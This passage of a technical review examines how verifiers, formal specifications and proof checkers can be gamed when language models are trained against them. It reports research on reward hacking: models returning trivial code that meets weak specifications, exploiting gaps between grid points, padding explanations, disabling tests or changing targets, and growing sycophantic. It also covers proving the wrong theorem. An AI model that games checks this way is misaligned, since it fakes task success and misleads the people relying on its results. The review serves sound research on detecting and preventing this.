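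Relations that reward only agreement can also reinforce an existing fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to misbehave in known ways and then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. One of these closely resembles a metamorphic relation. It pairs a plain question with a version that contains a misleading cue, such as the user's belief that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7), and trains the model to give its answer to the plain question both times.

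The methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Two methods reduced reward hacking in about 80% of runs, whereas no method reduced sycophancy in more than 42%. Africa and Mani suggest this happens because pressure for consistency removes unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour, whether good or bad. In their follow-up experiments, however, fine-tuning models on their own answers without selecting for consistency accounted for much of the reduction in reward hacking, so the reduction is weak evidence that agreement detects gaming.

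A designer can also use relations before there is any output to check. Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, had a language model rewrite programming tasks in equivalent ways before solving them, which improved the code's accuracy by up to 17%. They also used relations to turn existing tests into new ones. In one example, the new tests raised the share of code run during testing from about 85% to 97%. They kept a new test only if a reference solution passed it, so this use still depended on a program known to be correct.

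A relation is most informative in evaluation when training has not rewarded the model for satisfying it. Once the relation is part of the reward, the model may score well on it by using a shortcut that the relation does not detect. In the train experiment, the gap was near zero after training with the renaming check, which is good evidence that the model had not learned to list names. But because the same check supplied both the reward and the measurement, it could not have detected a model that described every train in full. A held-back test could use new trains labelled by the rule that generated the original task, since a list of descriptions of the original trains would usually fail on them.

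## Formal specifications and proof checkers

Most of the checks so far run a program on chosen inputs, so they can miss faults that occur only on other inputs. In formal verification, a developer describes the required behaviour in a formal language, and a computer checks a proof that the program behaves that way on every permitted input. The checker is a fixed program with no learned part. If training against it still rewards gaming, the cause cannot be estimation errors or untested inputs.

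### What a proof guarantees

A specification usually consists of a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. For a program that returns $P(x)$ on the input $x$, verification establishes that

$$Pre(x) \Rightarrow Post(x, P(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The specification requires nothing of the program on inputs that violate the precondition.

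In Dafny, developers write preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. They also add hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through a loop. Dafny translates the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *SpecRL*, 2026).

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians also write proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in the lecture notes *Lean* that the language's design suits AI. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it.

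Dafny and Lean both establish that something meets a formal statement. Neither can compare that statement with what its author had in mind.

### A proof that zeros merge two lists

The running example shows how wide this gap can be. Here is a Dafny program for merging, with a specification that requires a sorted output of the right length:

```
method Merge(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
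  requires Sorted(a) && Sorted(b)
  ensures Sorted(r) && |r| == |a| + |b|
{
  r := seq(|a| + |b|, i => 0);
}
```

`Sorted` means that no element is larger than a later one, and `|r|` is the length of the list `r`. The body's only line builds a list of zeros whose length is the sum of the two inputs' lengths.

It is easy to prove that the program meets its specification. The program constructs an output of the right length, and every element is 0, so the output is sorted because 0 ≤ 0. The proof holds for every pair of lists because it doesn't depend on the contents of `a` and `b`. Yet the program would have failed a single ordinary test with [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5] as inputs and the correct merge as the expected output. A proof that covers all inputs can therefore be weaker evidence than one test if it proves too little about the output for each input.

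Adding one line closes the hole:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a) + multiset(b)
```

This is the multiset condition from the earlier discussion of merging. An output of five zeros violates it for the inputs [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], so the program cannot be proved to meet the specification. Any program that passes verification merges every pair of sorted integer lists correctly.

An overly restrictive precondition can again let an incorrect program pass verification. If the specification also requires both inputs to be empty, the zeros program satisfies even the full postcondition, because it only has to return an empty list. If the precondition is `false`, which no input satisfies, every program passes.

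In a larger verified project, weak specifications can be discovered when other code depends on them. Dafny verifies a caller using only the specification of the method it calls. Huang and colleagues give the example of a caller that needs the largest element of an array. If the method's specification only requires a result no smaller than any element, Dafny cannot prove that the result is in the array, which the caller needs. But a training task usually has no caller whose verification would fail if the specification were too weak.

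### Reinforcement learning on weak specifications

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan's master's thesis from May 2026, describes how such omissions affected training. Tan gave a 7-billion-parameter model Dafny specifications derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and trained it to write the missing code. The reward included partial credit for code that Dafny could compile but not verify. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The abstract gives these figures as percentages of "verified reward", but they are not the share of programs that verified, because they include the partial credit.

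To find out where the gains came from, Tan looked at the model's answers to five held-out tasks throughout training. The answers quickly became very short and hardly changed between checkpoints, which would be strange if the model were learning to write more complicated programs.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's whole program was `result := 0`, which Dafny correctly verified for every permitted input. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification defined a function that computes $ab - a - b + 1$ and required the result to equal the function's value, and the model just called that function.

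Tan treats both as specification hacking, but only the Cowbell program is wrong. The farm program returns the right area on every input. The training exercise still failed, because it was supposed to teach the model to work out an algorithm. When the answer to a problem is a one-line formula, it is hard to specify the answer exactly without revealing the formula. The full merge specification doesn't have this problem, because it determines the right list without showing how to build it.

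Five tasks are enough to show how the model got its reward, but not how much of the overall gain came from hacking. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a broader set of 2,334 Dafny tasks on how faithful each specification was to the problem, how much it leaked and how hard the task was. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new training run on these, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the drop from 0.581 does not measure the earlier hacking either. The filter is also a learned judge, so its mistakes affect which objectives the exact verifier enforces.

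In a later experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract compares the 31.1% with 9.7%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward with one attempt. This experiment also penalised the model for changing the specification or writing `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything.

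### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong behaviour

Huang and colleagues reversed the task by giving a model a working program with its annotations removed and having it write the specification. Verification alone is a poor reward here, because every program satisfies the postcondition `true`. Their method, SpecRL, therefore also rewards a specification for rejecting outputs that the program could never produce.

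Huang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" differently from the testing literature. They call a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. If the program is correct, a specification that is sound in their sense is a complete oracle, and one that is complete in their sense is a sound oracle. Dafny proves only that the specification allows what the program does. SpecRL's "completeness score" estimates how well the specification excludes everything else, which testers would call soundness.

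To compute the score, SpecRL has a language model propose inputs, then runs the program on them to get the real outputs. The model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow, a technique related to mutation testing. Each input paired with a wrong output is a "spectest", and the score is the share of spectests that the specification rejects.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification below requires only that, for a non-empty array, the result is at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the array.

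| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The scores are 0.25 and 0.75. Neither specification restricts the result for an empty array, so both miss the last error.

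A specification earns 0.05 if SpecRL can extract it from the model's response, another 0.15 if the program compiles with it, and another 0.30 if the program verifies. Only then does the completeness score $s$ count, and the total is

$$r = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50\,s.$$

The two specifications in the table would earn 0.625 and 0.875.

Without further safeguards, the postcondition `true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed to verify would earn at most 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives no reward if the specification is vacuous, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, or if the model changes the program or uses an `assume` statement. But a postcondition can be almost useless without being vacuous. For example, requiring the largest-element program to return at least −1 rejects none of the four spectests, yet under the formula it earns more than an accurate specification that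 Dafny fails to prove.

#### Results

The main test used 232 long programs that were not in the training data. With one attempt per program, 10.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's annotated programs verified after SpecRL, compared with about 5.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The average completeness score rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. GPT-5.1's programs verified slightly more often (11.1%) but had a lower completeness score (19.6%). These absolute levels are much less impressive than the relative gains of 50% and 26% in the paper's abstract, which are for eight attempts.

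The completeness score also includes specifications that did not verify, since otherwise its average could not exceed 10.4%, the share that did. A specification that fails verification may reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage from the reward of a smaller model, its completeness score rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but its programs verified less often than before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the rejection of wrong behaviour seems to have taught the model to write specifications that also reject correct behaviour.

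Another experiment compared SpecRL with a reward that gives full credit to any specification provably at least as strong as a reference specification. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification required a match to exist whenever the program reported one, but allowed the program to report nothing when there was a match. This specification caught two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the comparison reward wrote a specification that added the missing requirement only for the first item in the list. That specification earned full credit but caught only five of the wrong outputs. The specification from SpecRL's model applied the requirement to the whole list and caught all eight.

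SpecRL treats the program as correct. If the merge program stops when one list runs out, SpecRL counts the correct merge of [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5] as an output the program can never produce. A specification that describes this bug exactly, and so rejects the correct merge, then gets the best possible score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how tightly a specification fits the program, and that it cannot recover an intention the code does not express.

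### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scores

Gaps between an objective and its purpose occur even in mathematics, where people's intentions are often unusually precise. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs that search for mathematical objects, and a scoring program rates what they find. The system often matched the best known results and sometimes improved on them, but it also found loopholes, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

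One kind of loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program checked it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at all eleven points but −1 at 0.05. A finer grid can catch this function but still miss one that oscillates faster. For a problem about polynomials on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues used a fairly coarse set of points during the search, then rechecked the results on finer ones. The system also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models when the set-up included them.

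Sometimes the score was accurate but favoured uninteresting solutions. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about graphs. Constant functions always give exact equality, so they cannot disprove the conjecture. The researchers therefore added a penalty for functions close to constant.

A surprising result is sometimes correct rather than a loophole. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, the researchers expected AlphaEvolve to confirm the limits they had worked out for an inequality. Its results suggested that the inequality held beyond those limits. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of the roots adding up to zero. The results led them to conjecture two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

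A score computed on a grid doesn't prove that a function is never negative, because it checks only the grid points. A formal proof covers every point between 0 and 1, so the system can't exploit the gaps between grid points. The remaining risk is that the system proves a theorem other than the intended one. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a later paper on AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended problem and to turn the results into theorems.

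### Proving the wrong theorem

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of conjectures stated in Lean. A model can solve a task by proving or disproving the conjecture, and the Lean kernel checks every solution. Nobody has to write separate checking code for each problem, so the formal statement is the only problem-specific part of the objective.

Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A version stating that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and all $n \geq 3$ is therefore false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake cannot produce a false success for a system that has to prove the statement, because no proof exists, but a system that may also disprove it can do so in one line.

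Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives a "theorem" that supposedly expresses the fact that primes greater than 2 are odd. The statement assumes that $p$ is prime and $p = 4$, and concludes that $p$ is odd. Lean accepts the proof because no number satisfies both assumptions.

Such errors can be hard to notice in real definitions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind started. The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true.

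Of the 291 errors, 140 misrepresented the problem, for example by leaving out an assumption, and 103 involved details of how Lean represents mathematical objects. In 16 cases the fault was in the informal source.

#### Erdős problems

Many of the statements come from an online catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem 728 asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, with $a$ and $b$ larger than $\varepsilon n$ and

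$$a + b > n + C \log n.$$

The original wording set no upper limit on $a + b$, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, choosing $a = b = n$ solves the problem. Both products are then $n!\,n!$, and $2n$ exceeds $n + C \log n$ once $n$ is large enough. The corrected version also requires $a + b < n + C' \log n$ for any chosen $C' > C$, which rules out this solution when $n$ is large.

The corrected problem was still open. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of it on 6 January 2026. This was the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

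AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI theorem prover, exposed the error in a draft statement of problem 918 by finding a trivial solution. The problem concerns the number of colours needed for infinite graphs, and the draft required certain parts of the graph to need exactly a countable infinity of colours. The statement now requires them to need at most that many, as an earlier paper by Erdős and András Hajnal had.

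A proof of a wrong formal statement can still settle the intended problem. The Lean version of problem 124 contained an extra assumption by mistake, but Aristotle's proof never used it. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, found an error in an existing Lean statement before it could matter. Their problem concerned arithmetic modulo a number $v$, and the statement accidentally allowed $v = 0$. ChatGPT wrote their entire Lean proof, thousands of lines of what they call "spaghetti code", but they carefully checked the statement themselves.

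### How people review formal statements

*Asking the Right Question*, a 2026 essay on formal methods, describes this division of labour as an advantage because people only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, instead of following a long argument by an AI system. Checking the statement is usually much less work, but it can still be difficult. According to Tan, a team of experts took a month just to state the main intermediate theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known formalisation project, in Lean.

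People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors also prove simple test statements about new definitions. For the polynomial definition, a test that $x + 1$ has only odd coefficients would have revealed the error. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly turns up faulty statements. A person checks any solution to an open problem before it counts, so an attempt to game a statement helps to repair it.

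An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove, so no honest solution could pass. Only the remaining three were weaker than intended, which meant that a proof that established too little could be accepted.

It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof, because the prover then cannot choose a more convenient one. In 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, and formal proofs confirmed both against statements already in the collection. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also used the collection's statement, with only technical changes. A tool called Comparator helps check that a submission proves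 the original statement. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends short challenge files that rely only on Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library.

Without such a file, readers can easily assume that the proof covers more than it does. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself.

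Even the statement of a theorem can be too long to check quickly. Xena reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Xena considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that the statement is right.

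This is good evidence against some errors but not others. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition removed a group from the list, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But if a loose definition added extra groups, the statement would be weaker and so easier to prove, just as the merge specification was easier to satisfy without its condition on the elements.

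## What happens when models are trained against flawed verifiers

A model can game a loose theorem statement or a weak test suite, but training does not always teach it to do so. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models with tests that regularly accepted wrong programs, and the models became almost as good at programming as those trained with much stronger tests. By contrast, a model trained in an experiment by Moya and colleagues reached a 99.4% pass rate, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. The outcome depends largely on what kind of errors the verifier makes and how often the model already produces responses that trigger them.

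### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. A verifier makes random errors if it rejects a fixed share of correct answers and accepts a fixed share of wrong ones, regardless of what else the answers contain. Its errors are systematic if they depend on the prompt and the response, for example, if it accepts any number within 10% of the right one. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

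Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$, so correct answers earn more on average whenever $a + b < 1$. If both rates are 20%, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. A theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues, cited by Egashira and colleagues, found that a model can still learn the task perfectly when $a + b < 1$.

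Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a model tolerates on MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of responses, which turns every advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A_i - fA_i = (1-2f)A_i,$$

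which has the right sign as long as $f$ is below one half. With $f$ at 20% or less, the late-training score of Qwen3 8B was within 1 percentage point of its score with correct test results. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% it was much larger. These figures come from only a few runs per setting. At 20%, for example, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

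Inverting the results of individual responses did more harm. When 10% of results were inverted, the final score averaged 0.863 over two runs, compared with 0.884 without errors. This is probably because these errors change which responses in a group look best.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, injected random errors into a verifier for grade-school mathematics problems. They concluded that false rejections hurt more than accepted errors, and that sampling more responses per problem cannot make up for a poor verifier. But the formula they fitted to the final accuracy of their larger model treats the two kinds of error almost identically. Relative to a perfect verifier, it predicts a change of

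$$0.565a - 0.936a^2 + 0.577b - 1.052b^2 - 1.978ab.$$

If the verifier never rejects correct answers, the formula predicts that accuracy peaks when the verifier accepts about 30% of wrong ones, at 8.5 points above the accuracy with a perfect verifier. If the verifier never accepts wrong answers, predicted accuracy peaks when it rejects about 27% of correct ones, at 7.9 points above the same baseline. Neither kind of error seems likely to produce a real benefit this large. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they advise caution about the first result. For their smaller model, the corresponding formula predicts that accepting 50% of wrong answers lowers accuracy by about 14 points, while rejecting 50% of correct answers lowers it by about 10.

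False rejections clearly hurt training, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses in which the verifier rejects every correct one. *TinyV* (2025) measures this effect as a fall in the share of prompts whose responses receive mixed rewards, and finds that reducing false rejections improves training.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A test suite that misses an edge case misses it every time, so its errors do not average out over training. Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by adding simple flaws to an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the unmodified verifier, their two models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

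Systematic false rejections only delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy rose and then stalled. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every response earned the same reward and the models had little to learn from.

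When the verifier instead accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy stalled at a lower level than with the unmodified verifier. When the accepted word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

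Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage from its true correctness, then average over the responses $S_t$ that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. Each correct response has a true advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. A word that appears in both correct responses and two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a word that appears only in four wrong responses has −0.58. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training.

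The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. For example, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. The modified verifier initially made fewer errors but did more damage, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the correct verifier for one step in ten mostly fixed training that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger in their responses but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

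These results are consistent with those of Plesner and colleagues, who redrew the verifier's errors each time the model attempted a problem and so did not study persistent blind spots. A model can learn to produce wrong responses that a verifier systematically accepts, but it cannot seek out those accepted at random. It can also learn to avoid a systematic false rejection, provided the verifier still accepts some other correct response. Mitsuhashi and colleagues studied only random errors, so even a firm result from their experiment would not show that false acceptances are safer than false rejections in a real verifier.

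### The conditions for reward to rise while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues mathematically analyse training against a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They model training as gradient flow, in which the model's weights move continuously in the direction that increases the reward fastest. This leaves out the randomness of sampling and the size of individual steps.

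Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The expected reward is $p$, and the probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. With a dot for the rate of change, correctness changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

Correctness therefore falls when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, that is, when accepted errors displace correct responses faster than overall acceptance grows. Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that reward rises and correctness falls between some two times in a training period if and only if this inequality holds at some moment in that period.

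Suppose the verifier initially accepts 50% of a model's responses and 20% of the accepted responses are wrong, so 40% of all responses are correct. If the acceptance rate rises to 60% and the error rate among accepted responses rises to 25%, the share of all responses that are correct rises to 45%. If that error rate instead rises to 40%, the correct share falls to 36%, although the reward increases by the same amount in both cases.

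A further result describes what makes $q$ grow. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the changes in the weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses respectively. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term accounts for how accepted errors contribute more to the update when they are already common.

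In a model with only three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable weight for each, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$. Errors therefore grow as a share of accepted responses only if they already make up more than half of them. A language model's responses all depend on the same weights, so its threshold can be higher or lower. In simulations with simple policies, Moya and colleagues found that correctness improved when the initial share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

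The training record cannot show this decline, because it does not depend on whether accepted responses are actually correct. A run in which every accepted response is correct can produce the same prompts, responses, rewards and weights as a run in which many are wrong. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no method relying only on the record can guarantee to reduce accepted wrong responses without also reducing correct responses.

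The correction uses audits, which show whether particular accepted responses are correct. It adjusts the weights to make the audited errors less probable, after removing any part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Any resulting fall in accepted errors is then matched by an equal gain in correct responses. The guarantee requires a strong enough correction, audits that cover all the accepted errors the model produces, and a verifier with no false rejections.

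To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it earned full reward. After ordinary training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses but only 2.2% were correct, the result mentioned at the start of this section. With the correction, 97.2% of responses were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

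The experiment made hacking unusually easy to learn. Besides supplying the hint, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. The experiment shows how completely a model can come to rely on a loophole it knows about, but provides little evidence about how models discover loopholes.

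### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The errors in these experiments were artificial. Zhang instead used the real tests that come with MBPP, about three per exercise, and compared them with about 105 additional tests per exercise from a later project. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, five times with each set of tests, and chose the main comparison before the runs.

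On new exercises, the models trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the analysis put the largest plausible difference at 0.75 points. Yet the original tests had often rewarded incorrect code. On exercises that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of problems with the additional tests, such as invalid inputs.

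The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests did not grow significantly during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. Two other small models gave similar results, and doubling the length of training did not increase the share of failures either. Zhang concludes that training against the tests rewarded existing mistakes but did not introduce new ones, though this may not hold for larger models or longer tasks.

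### How a few bad examples can start the hacking

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a more deliberate kind of exploit. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file that defines the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can earn the reward by changing the target or by making the test always return "true". A separate program checks the expression against the original problem, but its result doesn't affect the reward.

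When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The other six improved at the task, although they could have used the same loophole.

The researchers then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the flawed test, so they also kept the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. Most of these models began to hack during later reinforcement learning, many within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B reached a hacking rate of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

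The bad examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without such examples changed the target to a number it could reach. In a follow-up on three small models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of hacks from 5% to 20%. Hacking generally started later with the smallest share.

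The behaviour carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a language-model monitor classed 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as hacks before training and 38% afterwards. These figures are approximate, since the monitor's judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with people's.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking close to zero and gave the best true performance, about 78%. Reducing the reward whenever the model edited a protected part of the files also worked fairly well. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests stopped most hacking, but the model also stopped solving the problems.

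*Countdown-Code* and the MBPP experiment both suggest that the model's starting point matters a great deal. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that had seen one exploit could use it on every problem, whereas the wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests had no method in common.

### Measuring the damage with an exact reward

Arunkumar V and Gandhudi compared several flawed verifiers using their authorization policies, for which a program can compute the true reward of every response. The models had to explain why a policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested.

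A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped. The exact reward combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall $R$ is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length or naming the wrong decision, the reward is

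$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If three features explain a decision and the model cites those three plus five others, $P$ is 0.375, $R$ is 1 and the reward is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives the same explanation the maximum reward, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and measured the *selection error* of each before training. Given two explanations with different true rewards, this is the probability that the verifier scores the worse one higher, with ties counted as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

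| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| 5% noise | randomly misreads cited features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | as above | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
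| 30% noise | as above | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | one rule is missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | may misread cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from the training tasks, and the others come from a separate set of constructed explanations.

When trained against the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new policies while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

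The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every response full reward because nearly every response named the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Noise weakened the training signal without encouraging a particular shortcut. The coarse categories, the outdated policy and the judge did little or no harm because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

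The 15% noise did much more damage here than similar rates did in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, partly because the rate applies to each of ten features separately. At least one feature is therefore misread in about 80% of responses ($1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$).

Selection error alone does not predict the damage, because the outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but rarely changed the model. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi therefore multiplied selection error by the share of steps that provided a signal. In their original runs, damage rose with this product. It rose about 2.3 times as steeply for verifiers that overestimated the quality of explanations as for those that underestimated it.

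The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from training with the sufficiency verifier instead of the exact reward was 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with other software, models and settings. It was statistically clear in seven of the ten. None of the several explanations tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, accounted for the smaller effect. Verifiers that overestimated quality again did more damage, but the ratio was too uncertain to confirm the original figure.

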